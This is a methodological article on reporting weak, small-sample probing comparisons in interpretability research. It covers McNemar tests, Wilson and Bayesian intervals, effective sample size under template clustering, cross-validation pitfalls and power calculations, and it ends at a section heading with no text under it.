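# Small samples and underpowered probing results: how to report weak findings in interpretability research

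## What a probing comparison measures

Researchers use probing to find out what information a neural network carries in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They record a language model's activations on a set of labelled sentences and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations. The label may be the tense of a sentence, whether it is grammatical, or the emotion it expresses. If the probe predicts well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the label.

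Most published claims are comparisons, such as that one layer carries more information about tense than another, or that a large model carries more than a small one. Such a claim rests on the difference between two scores. Many probing datasets have only a few hundred sentences, and some classes have far fewer. With so few sentences, a comparison can miss a real difference or show a large one by chance.

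### From sentences to a score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probing score depends on the probing dataset, the probe and the performance measure as well as the model under study.

The researcher starts by labelling sentences. Each label defines a class, whose size is the number of sentences with that label. For *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 11,854 short texts for the concept of ambition. The concept is present in half of the texts and absent from the other half, so each class has 5,927 members.

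Next, the researcher runs each sentence through the model, keeping the model's weights frozen, and records the activations at a chosen layer. A layer produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher has to choose what to use, such as the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. Because of this choice, two studies of the same layer can measure quite different things. At the very first layer of Llama-3-8B, before any processing of context, Abdelwahab and colleagues got close to 50% accuracy, which is chance, from the last token's vector and 87% from the average.

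Then comes training. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a standard form, the logistic classifier. With h for the recorded vector, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a constant, the probe's estimate that a sentence carries the label is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Training picks the w and b that maximize the average probability of the correct labels minus a penalty for large weights. The researcher uses a separate validation set to choose the penalty's strength.

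The score has to come from held-out sentences, which the probe was not trained on. A vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,096 weights, enough to separate a few hundred training sentences perfectly even if their labels were random. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), for example, uses between 39 and 60 sentences per class and leaves ordinary supervised probes out of its results because they tended to overfit.

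Accuracy is the share of held-out sentences that the probe classifies correctly, so 48 right out of 60 is 80%. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive sentence above a random negative one, counting ties as half, and chance is 0.5. If 8 of the 60 sentences are positive, there are 8 × 52 = 416 pairs of one positive and one negative sentence, and an AUC of 0.75 means that the probe scores the positive sentence higher in the equivalent of 312 pairs.

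When sentences are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and uses each part in turn as the test set. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-part version in which each run trains on four parts, validates on one and tests on one. With 300 sentences, each run tests on 50, and after six runs every sentence has one test score.

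A probe's score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is chance, which is 50% for two classes of equal size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies probes to 25 models on 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The share of datasets with a successful probe ranges from 13.4% for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Where probes are unsuccessful, accuracy is around 50%. Stricter baselines include networks with random weights and control tasks with random labels.

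A probe's score can also be compared with that of a second probe. Zhu and colleagues define a comparison problem as a pair of configurations, each made up of a task, an encoder (the model and layer that supply the vectors) and a classifier. The two configurations use the same task, and usually only the encoder or the classifier differs, because if both differed, it would be unclear which one had changed the score.

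Whatever the yardstick, a high score shows that a simple classifier can decode the label from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov stresses that the model and the probe learn separately. He cites experiments in which removing a property such as part of speech from the activations did not necessarily hurt the model's word prediction much, even where probes had found the property easily. Other experiments he cites show that models do sometimes use decodable information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly classes probing as observational evidence. Testing more sentences would measure decodability more precisely, but it would not show whether the model uses the information.

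### Why so many probing datasets are small

Zhu and colleagues found that datasets in common probing suites range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. The large datasets are large because their labels are easy to produce. For *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) took sentences from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser for the grammatical information. This gave them 100,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test sentences for each of ten tasks. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses the same tasks and dataset sizes to compare layers.

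Even a large dataset can leave few test examples per label. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses 36,308 examples across 28 emotion labels and reserves 15% for testing. That leaves about 5,400 test examples, or fewer than 200 per label on average.

Parsers can't label subtle concepts, so someone has to write sentences that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, then check that other people read them as intended. One set used in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024) has 60 sentence pairs with 30 human ratings per sentence, or 3,600 judgements for 120 sentences. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT, an early language model, on commonsense inference, role reversal and negation, using sets of 34, 88 and 88 items from experiments on human readers. (These tests measure word prediction and involve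 no trained probe, but they have the same sample-size problem.) She acknowledges that the sets are small and argues that their value lies in careful design. This is a fair defence of the sentences, but careful design doesn't make a comparison between two models more precise.

Language models can now write the sentences, but people still have to check the sentences or their labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts and had another prompted model assign the final labels. To check that model, students labelled only 360 to 600 examples per concept by hand, and the team described some of the examples as quite subjective. For *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) paid about $25 for GPT-3 to enlarge Ettinger's role-reversal set to 1,500 sentences, and had to discard roughly two thirds of the output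 by hand.

Small datasets are still common in interpretability research, and there is little methodological work on them. Belinkov noted in 2021 that there had been little study of how a probing dataset's size affects results. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes many interpretability findings as based on small sets of examples or on qualitative assessment.

### Sixty sentences and two layers

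This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher wants to know where in a language model different ways of turning down a request are easiest to decode. She writes sentences of five kinds, trains probe A on the activations of one layer and probe B on those of another, and tests both on the same 60 held-out sentences: 20 plain refusals, 14 excuses, 10 delays, 8 counter-offers and 8 changes of subject. Before looking at any results, she decides that a gap between the layers would matter to her question only if it were at least 5 percentage points. This threshold, her difference of interest, equals 3 of the 60 test sentences.

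Probe A classifies 48 sentences correctly (80%) and probe B 42 (70%). Sentence by sentence, the results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 39 | 9 | 48 |
| A wrong | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 60 |

Among the 8 changes of subject, A gets 6 right and B gets 4.

A's layer may really be better, or these 60 sentences may just happen to suit it. The null hypothesis is that the two probes would do equally well over all the sentences the researcher might have written. The 39 sentences that both probes get right and the 9 that both get wrong provide no evidence about which probe is better. The other 12 sentences are discordant, meaning that exactly one probe classifies each correctly. A is right on 9 of them and the other probe on 3.

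The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant sentence is as likely to favour B as A, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses of a fair coin split 9 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 15% of the time, so p is about 0.15. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for two probes on the same sentences. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this result is not significant.

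A confidence interval gives a range of values for the true difference that are compatible with the data. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true difference. The usual approximation gives an interval of about −1 to 21 points for A's lead of 10 points. That range includes both no difference and a difference four times as large as the one she cares about.

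The same 60 sentences are enough to compare each probe with a baseline that always answers "plain refusal", which would score 33%. The 95% interval for B, the weaker probe, runs from roughly 57% to 80%, so there is little doubt that both layers carry decodable information about the five classes. The data don't settle how the layers rank. Abdelwahab and colleagues had about 2,370 test examples for ambition, enough to distinguish some layers. If each example counts as independent, the margin around an accuracy of 91% is a little over 1 point either way. That is easily enough to separate layer 1 of Llama-3-8B (81%) from layer 15 (91%), but hardly enough to separate layer 15 from layer 32 (92%).

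Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. Shivagunde and colleagues calculated that Ettinger's 88-sentence role-reversal set had a power of 0.26 to separate the two models that did best on it. A study with that power would miss a real difference of that size about three times out of four. With the 1,500 new sentences, the power to separate the top two models rose to 0.72, still below 0.8.

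### Two ways to misread a small sample

One error is to conclude that there is no difference because none was found. The researcher with p = 0.15 would make this error if she wrote that the two layers encode refusals equally well. Her interval extends to 21 points, so her data don't rule out a large advantage for A.

Ettinger's negation items provide an example with real models. On the 18 affirmative sentences, such as "A robin is a bird", three of the models that Shivagunde and colleagues list score 100% and six score 94.4%, a difference of one sentence. These nine models look tied, but on their 750 new affirmative sentences the scores range from 44.0% to 63.3%. The new sentences were also much harder, which accounts for some of the wider spread, because nearly perfect scores leave little room for models to differ. Even so, 18 sentences would have been too few to reveal most of that spread.

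Reporting the confidence interval beside the p-value gives some protection against all-or-nothing readings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret statistical results, finds that readers who see an interval are less likely to conclude flatly that an effect is present or absent, although many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

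The opposite error is to treat a lucky gap as a discovery. In the invented example, A scores 75% and B 50% on changes of subject. This 25-point lead is a difference of only two sentences out of 8, too few to show what A's layer specialises in. Each sentence is worth 12.5 points, so the smallest nonzero gap is more than twice the 5-point difference of interest. Small classes can therefore produce large percentage gaps when only one or two sentences differ.

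Something similar may have happened with role reversal. On the original 88 sentences, RoBERTa-large led ALBERT-xxlarge by 55.7% to 50.0%, a margin of five sentences. On the 1,500 new ones, ALBERT-xxlarge led by 29.0% to 26.1%, and this time the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Both scores fell sharply, so the new set differs from the old one in more than size, and the reversal could be partly due to the sentences GPT-3 wrote. Still, a five-sentence difference was too small to justify reporting the original ranking as a fact about the two models.

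## How many independent observations a probing dataset contains

The p-value and the intervals for probes A and B assume that the 60 test sentences are independent observations. Two sentences are independent if a probe's result on one doesn't help predict its result on the other. Probing datasets often break this condition because researchers write many sentences from a small amount of material. Suppose the researcher in the invented example wrote 12 requests, such as a neighbour asking to borrow a car, and five replies to each. Her 60 test sentences then come from 12 templates. If something about the car request causes errors, a probe will probably get several of the five replies wrong, and those errors together are little more than one piece of evidence.

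### What counts as one observation

| Rows that look separate | What they share | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from one sentence | Context, and usually the label | The sentence |
| Sentences from one template | Wording and topic | The template |
| The two halves of a minimal pair | Everything except the contrast under study | The pair |
| Paraphrases of one sentence | Meaning | The original sentence |
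| Cross-validation folds | Most of their training sentences | The sentence, or the template if there are templates |
| Runs with different random seeds | The whole dataset | The dataset, so all the runs count once |

Treating every token as a row inflates the count most. For example, 60 sentences of 20 tokens would give 1,200 rows but only 60 labelled sentences. A language model's layers pass information between tokens, so vectors from the same sentence tend to be alike. A probe trained on some of these vectors can label the rest correctly just because they are similar. Using one vector per sentence avoids this. If each token has its own label, such as its part of speech, extra tokens from the same sentence add information, but less than the same number of tokens from new sentences.

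When a dataset is built from templates, what to count as one independent observation depends on the claim. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed six language models for traces of gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute they wrote 340 minimal pairs, such as one sentence about a man and the same sentence about a woman. Of the 340 contexts, 220 come from putting 44 professions into five sentence frames each. The pair is a reasonable unit for a claim about these particular contexts, but for a claim about professions in general, those 220 contexts supply only 44 cases.

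In a minimal pair, shared wording may raise a probe's score for both sentences, so that the probe gets the positive one right and the negative one wrong. The two results are then negatively correlated, and the pair can give a more precise estimate of accuracy than two unrelated sentences would. The correlation can also be positive, so it is safer to calculate with whole pairs than with individual sentences.

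Paraphrases can show how much a probing result depends on wording, but they don't increase the number of independent situations tested. Hai and Li had a language model rewrite their template sentences and kept 208 pairs that still contained the group word. AUC stayed at 0.98 or above, but the distance between the two classes, measured against the spread within them, fell by roughly half. For age in GPT-2 Small, it fell from 18.8 to 7.6. Much of the original distance had come from the regular wording of the templates.

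### From 60 sentences to 20

A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number. Let n be the number of sentences, m the number per template, and ρ the correlation between a probe's results on two sentences from the same template. If each result has variance σ², the sum of the m results from one template has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because every ordered pair of sentences adds a covariance of ρσ². The average over all n sentences then has variance

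(σ² / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor on the right is the design effect, which is how much the clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 60 sentences, 5 from each of 12 templates, and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20. It would be 60 if results for sentences from the same template were uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 12 if the probe always succeeded or failed on them together (ρ = 1). Adding more sentences to the same templates hardly helps, because with ρ = 0.5 the effective sample size stays below 24 however many the researcher adds.

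With an effective sample size of 20, the interval for probe B's accuracy widens from 57–80% to about 48–85%. The whole interval is still well above the 33% that a constant answer would score, so the data still support the finding that both layers carry decodable information. The comparison between the layers gets weaker, by an amount that depends on ρ for the sentence-by-sentence difference between the probes. This ρ may well be lower than for either probe alone, because subtracting one result from the other removes difficulty that both probes share. If it is also 0.5, the interval for A's 10-point lead, −1 to 21 points, widens to about −9 to 29. The p-value of 0.15 is also too small in that case, because it was calculated as if the 12 discordant sentences were independent.

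Nobody knows ρ in advance, but the test results themselves contain an estimate of the clustering. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a method from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, to language model evaluations. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average, and a 95% interval extends about two of them either way.) With sᵢ for the score on sentence i, s̄ for the average score and SE₀ for the ordinary standard error,

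SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different sentences from the same template. If such sentences tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. To compare two probes, the researcher puts the difference between their scores in place of the score.

The correction can be large or negligible. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions in 1,045 groups. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of this ratio. DROP's questions are therefore equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, and RACE-H's to about 2,900, even though RACE-H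 has fewer questions.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) already computes clustered and paired intervals from a table with one row per item, using decades-old statistical routines. With only 12 templates, as in the invented example, though, a clustered standard error is unstable and tends to be too small. It is simpler to calculate A's lead within each template and run an ordinary t-test on the 12 leads.

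### More dimensions than sentences

Small samples also cause trouble in training, because a linear probe with enough weights can fit even random labels. *Constraining classifiers in molecular analysis* cites Thomas Cover's proof that such a perfect fit becomes more likely as the number of dimensions grows. Unless the vectors line up in some special way, a linear probe on d-dimensional vectors can fit every possible labelling of d + 1 sentences and half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) sentences. GPT-2 Small has 768-dimensional activations, so a probe on one of its layers can fit any labels on 769 sentences and has an even chance of fitting random labels on 1,538.

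In Hai and Li's mixed datasets, only 30% of the sentences mentioned a demographic group, and the other 70% had random labels. The probes still reached an AUC of about 1 on their training sentences, but with 300 sentences the cross-validated AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73.

The same excess of dimensions distorts measures of distance between classes. Hai and Li use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between class averages in units of the spread within classes. They generated 300 artificial data points in 768 dimensions with no difference between the classes, so the true distance was zero. The estimate calculated from all the data at once was 3.24. In their model, a true distance of 3.24 would let a probe reach an AUC of 0.99.

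The 3.24 comes from small errors in the class averages, each of which is slightly off in each of the 768 dimensions. Squaring the gap in each dimension makes every term positive, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. With 150 points per class and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, the expected squared gap is 768 × (1/150 + 1/150) = 10.24, and its square root is 3.2.

Cross-fitting removes most of the error. The researcher splits the data, estimates the gap in each half and multiplies the two estimates instead of squaring one. Errors from different halves are independent, so their products are as often negative as positive and tend to cancel. This brought the estimate down to 0.50, but a researcher who took that estimate at face value would still expect an AUC of 0.64 from pure noise.

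### Keeping related sentences on one side of the split

A highly flexible probe can learn to recognise templates. If sentences from the same template appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may score well without learning anything about the concept. A grouped split prevents this by putting all sentences from a template in the same set.

The danger is greatest when each template occurs with only one label. *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* examines this arrangement in brain-imaging research, where a class such as "animals" may consist of repeated pictures of four particular animals. In the paper's example, two classes of four subclasses each had almost the same average, yet a linear classifier with two-fold cross-validation got 70.9% right. Accuracy averaged 71.1% when the eight subclasses were regrouped into two arbitrary, evenly mixed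 classes in each of the 18 possible ways. The classifier had learned which subclass went with which label, and the test half contained the same subclasses. If the invented researcher had used the car request only for excuses, a probe could likewise score well by recognising cars instead of excuses.

Most of this advantage disappears when each template occurs with every label. In Hai and Li's data, each context occurs with both labels, and random folds raised AUC by at most 0.011 over grouped folds. They still recommend grouped folds as the default because ordinary text isn't balanced this way. Running both kinds of split takes little extra compute and measures how much information leaks from training to test.

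The way a dataset is split can also push accuracy below chance. If 30 positive and 30 negative sentences have activations that carry no information about the label, holding out one sentence at a time can give 0% accuracy. When the held-out sentence is positive, the training set has 29 positive and 30 negative sentences. A probe that learns nothing from the activations predicts the larger class, negative, and is wrong. The reverse happens when the held-out sentence is negative. The effect is milder with larger test sets, but it remains because a label that is overrepresented in training is underrepresented in the test set.

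Splitting minimal pairs between the training and test sets can push a probe's accuracy well below 50%. "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" may have very similar vectors but opposite labels in a dataset about negation, so a probe trained with one of them tends to give the other the same label, which is wrong. Accuracy that low is therefore more likely to come from the split than from the model encoding the concept backwards. Keeping both sentences of a pair in the same set prevents this and keeps the labels balanced in both sets. Hai and Li did so and saw AUCs below 0.5 only where the signal was too weak to detect.

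### Folds and seeds as false replicates

The scores from different cross-validation folds are not independent measurements. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their sentences, and each test sentence is a training sentence in the other nine runs.

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that compared predictive models with tests on cross-validation results. In 204 of them, the test wrongly assumed that the folds were independent. The researchers then took two copies of a dataset and independently scrambled the same share of labels in each, so that neither resulting model could be better on average. The usual tests should have had a false positive rate of at most 5%, but the rate was about 19% with one run of ten-fold cross-validation and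 77% with 30 repeats.

More repeats made the tests worse because two equally good models almost always differ slightly on any particular dataset, and each repeat measures that chance difference again. As repeats are added, a test that counts them as new data gives smaller p-values, and its false-positive rate approaches 100%. Using per-example results instead of fold averages didn't help. On one of the datasets, it raised the false-positive rate for a single ten-fold run from 24% to 38%. McNemar's test on results pooled from all folds has the same weakness. The hypothetical researcher avoids it by testing on one held-out set, but her result then applies only to the two probes she trained, not to probes she might have trained on other sentences.

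There is no simple correction, because one run can't separate the true variance from the correlation between folds. On average, the variance among folds equals the true variance times one minus that correlation. *Cross-validation* (2021) cites a proof that no unbiased estimate of the variance exists from one run, and proposes a nested procedure that estimates the error with further rounds of splitting. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) derives intervals that become exact as the dataset grows, but they may be inaccurate with only 60 sentences. Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the data in half repeatedly, so that each pair of halves gives two independent results.

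Random seeds are an even weaker form of repetition. In most probing studies a new seed only deals the same sentences into new folds. Hai and Li measured the consequences for probes directly. On one held-out set with n₊ positive and n₋ negative sentences, the AUC of an uninformative probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)),

which is 0.033 for 300 sentences in two equal classes. They then ran their full procedure, with five grouped folds and five seeds, on pure noise. They repeated this 1,000 times in most settings and counted how often a one-sided test at the 0.05 level found a signal.

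| Spread that the test assumes | False-positive rate at a nominal 0.05 |
|---|---|
| σ₀ / √5 (five seeds count as independent) | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| σ₀ (five seeds count once) | 0.067 to 0.110 |
| 1.4 σ₀ | 0.017 to 0.041 |

Hai and Li report false positive rates of 0.22 to 0.37 for independent seeds, but the 0.37 comes from a deliberately flawed setting in which they drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so many occurred twice. In that setting, even the 1.4 σ₀ test had a rate of 0.12. All these rates are for a single test, and a study that runs many tests is more likely to get at least one false positive.

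A chance pattern in the sentences appears under all five seeds, so averaging over seeds barely reduces it, but dividing by √5 assumes that it shrinks by more than half. In one setting with 300 sentences, the true spread was 1.20 σ₀. A test that assumes a spread of σ₀/√5 has its threshold at 1.645σ₀/√5 = 0.74 σ₀ above chance, which is only 0.61 true standard deviations. Noise should exceed that threshold 27% of the time, which matches the rate of 0.270 that Hai and Li measured.

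The other error comes from cross-validation, which widened the spread to between 1.17 and 1.31 times σ₀. Suppose two sentences have similar vectors by accident. If they have the same label, training on either one helps the probe classify the other correctly. If their labels differ, training on either one makes the probe more likely to misclassify the other. Cross-validation uses each sentence for both training and testing, so the coincidence counts twice, and AUCs scatter further from 0.5 in both directions while their average stays the same. A spread of 1.4 σ₀ covers the largest widening that Hai and Li saw, with some margin. This figure is specific to their procedure, and a researcher with different folds or probes would have to run her own noise test. For a fixed probe and one held-out set of independent sentences, σ₀ needs no correction.

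Random seeds supply independent evidence when they change something the claim is about. Five language models trained from different random starting weights are five observations of what training produces, even if all five are probed with the same sentences.

### Cross-validation error in brain decoding

Neuroscientists met these problems before interpretability researchers did. They train classifiers on brain scans to predict what a person was looking at, or a diagnosis, and they too have many measurements and few cases. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, counted 642 such studies with a median of 89 samples. He simulated two classes that a linear classifier could tell apart with 75% accuracy, estimated that accuracy by cross-validation, and checked the estimate on 10,000 new cases. These are his results for 50 random splits with a fifth of the data held out each time:

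| Samples | Error bar calculated from the splits | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 points |
| 100 | ±2.0 points | ±8.1 points |
| 300 | ±1.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 points | ±2.1 points |

One estimate in ten falls outside the actual range. Holding out one sample at a time gave somewhat larger errors. Varoquaux's rule of thumb is ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. A classifier that already knew the best possible rule had almost the same errors, so they come mainly from having few test cases, not from unstable training. Errors on real scans were no smaller than in the simulation. These figures apply to a single score. Two probes tested on the same sentences share part of the error, so the difference between their scores can be estimated more precisely.

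Varoquaux also took real scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so any classifier should have scored 50%. He tried almost 50 common variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%, but with four sessions the highest was 71%.

*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports a study by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets of artificial noise with meaningless labels. They attributed this to small samples being a poor approximation of true randomness. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* disputes that explanation. In its simulations, a separate test set or a nested procedure gave chance-level results on average at every sample size, and averages were inflated only when the validation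 method mixed training and test data. The two findings are compatible. Individual scores on a small test set scatter widely around chance, so 70% will sometimes turn up by luck, but the average score on meaningless labels rises above chance only if information from the test data leaks into training.

Varoquaux still calls cross-validation the best tool, and other brain-imaging work supports this view. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* examines links between body mass index and single brain measurements, a simpler task than decoding. In small samples the links looked strong, but the estimated effects turned negative when cross-validation tested them on held-out people.

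## The smallest difference a small dataset can detect

The fewer independent test sentences a comparison has, the larger a difference must be for a statistical test to detect it. The smallest detectable differences are lowest if all 60 of the hypothetical researcher's sentences are counted as independent. If her 12 templates reduce the effective sample size to 20, each of those differences becomes larger.

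### Intervals from a handful of sentences

Probe A classifies 6 of the 8 changes of subject correctly, or 75%. With p̂ for the observed accuracy and n for the number of sentences, the usual 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results has a nearly normal distribution. For 6 out of 8, it gives an interval of 45% to 105%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. If A had got all 8 sentences right, the interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty about the probe's accuracy.

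Both failures occur because the formula calculates the spread from the observed accuracy as if it were the true one, so a lucky score near 100% also makes the estimated spread too small. If a probe's true accuracy is 75%, it will get all 8 sentences right 10% of the time, and the interval will shrink to a single point at 100%. It will get 3 or fewer right another 3% of the time, and the interval will lie entirely below 75%. The interval therefore contains the true accuracy only 87% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

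The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the spread from each candidate value instead. It includes every accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n) of θ. Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

A score of 6 correct out of 8 sentences has a 95% Wilson interval of 41 to 93%. The same 75% accuracy on 60 sentences (45 correct) has an interval of 63 to 84%. If the true accuracy is 75%, Wilson intervals computed from 8 sentences contain it 97% of the time.

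| 95% interval | 6 of 8 right | 8 of 8 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 45 to 105% | 100 to 100% |
| Wilson | 41 to 93% | 68 to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 35 to 97% | 63 to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 40 to 93% | 66 to 100% |

The exact interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, then after 6 right answers and 2 wrong ones there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy lies between 40 and 93%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't support that kind of statement, although readers often assume it does.

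Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated results from language model evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies, generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. Normal 95% intervals contained it too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also did badly. If all 8 observed answers are correct, for example, every resample gives 100%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at every size. The simulation drew its true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution, Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than normal ones.

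The problem is harder when questions come in related groups. In their simulations of this case, clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow when the dataset was small. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups came close to the right coverage at every dataset size.

### Comparing probes A and B

Probe B gets 4 of the 8 changes of subject right, with a Wilson interval of 22 to 78%, which overlaps heavily with A's. Because both probes were tested on the same sentences, they should be compared by their sentence-by-sentence differences rather than by their separate intervals. The difference is 1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right, and 0 elsewhere.

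Over all 60 sentences, A alone is right on 9 and B alone on 3. The average difference is 6/60, or 10 points. Its standard error is

√((12/60 − 0.10²) / 60) = 0.056,

and 1.96 standard errors either way gives the interval of −1 to 21 points. This is also a normal approximation, but with 60 sentences and a difference far from its extremes it does little harm. A Bayesian calculation that gives the four cells of the researcher's table a uniform prior yields about −2 to 21 points. Throwing away the pairing and treating the two scores as independent would widen the Bayesian interval to about −5.5 to 25. In simulations of small paired datasets, Bowyer and colleagues found that the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true difference too rarely. They recommend a paired Bayesian method because it can give narrower intervals than an unpaired one, which they call a reasonable and simpler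 alternative.

McNemar's test comes in several versions, and they give different p-values for the same 9 and 3 discordant sentences:

- The exact version, which treats the discordant sentences as coin tosses, gives 2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096 = 0.146.
- The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split on each side. It subtracts 220 / 4,096 from the exact value and gives 0.092.
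- The asymptotic version divides the difference in counts by the square root of their sum, 6 / √12 = 1.73, and reads the p-value from the normal distribution. It gives 0.083.

None of the p-values is below 0.05, so the choice of test doesn't change the result here, but it can in other cases. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes a medical study of 21 children with 7 discordant cases in one direction and 1 in the other. The exact p-value is 0.070, the mid-p value is 0.039 and the asymptotic value is 0.034.

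The exact test's false-positive rate never exceeds the nominal 5%, but in small samples it is far below that, because the possible p-values are few and widely spaced. With 12 discordant sentences, for example, the p-value drops from 0.146 for a 9–3 split to 0.039 for 10–2. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios. With 35 to 60 pairs, it averaged 2.1% for the exact test, 3.7% for mid-p and 4.4% for the asymptotic test. Mid-p never exceeded 5%, while the asymptotic test sometimes did, by at most 0.4 percentage points. They advise against ever using the exact test, because a needlessly low false-positive rate reduces power.

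Mid-p has since become a common choice. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, notes that it is often preferred in small to moderate samples. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, switches to mid-p when fewer than 20 examples are discordant. The exact test still suits a researcher who needs a guaranteed limit on false positives. Researchers should choose the version before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever gives the smallest p-value.

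### The power to detect 5 points

The researcher cares about differences of 5 points or more. To calculate her power to detect a 5-point difference, she also has to assume how often the probes disagree. They disagree on 12 of her 60 sentences, so 20% is a reasonable assumption. A true difference of 5 points then means A alone is right on 12.5% of all possible sentences and B alone on 7.5%.

In a test set of 60, this would produce about 12 discordant sentences on average, with 7.5 in A's favour and 4.5 in B's. With 12 discordant sentences, the exact test requires a split of at least 10 to 2 for significance. A split that uneven is unlikely if the true difference is only 5 points, and the power averaged over all possible numbers of discordant sentences is about 0.08. The mid-p test raises the power to about 0.12, so she would still miss a real 5-point difference nearly nine times out of ten.

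With ψ for the share of discordant sentences and δ for the true difference, a normal approximation gives the number of sentences needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level:

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ².

Here 1.96 sets the significance threshold and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, because a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of being less than 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. With ψ = 0.20 and δ = 0.05, n is about 625. The exact test needs about 40 more examples.

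With n fixed at 60, solving for δ gives a minimum detectable difference of about 16 points. If the true difference were that large, the expected 12 discordant sentences would split about 11 to 1. The exact test's power at 16 points is 0.78, so the approximation is close enough here. The researcher's dataset can therefore reliably detect only differences more than three times as large as the one she cares about.

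These figures come from the design and the 5-point difference she chose in advance. Using the observed 10-point lead in the formula instead would add no information beyond the p-value. With 60 sentences, the exact test requires a lead of at least 10 points for significance, so if the true difference is 5 points, any significant estimate will be at least double the true value.

### Why the rate of disagreement matters

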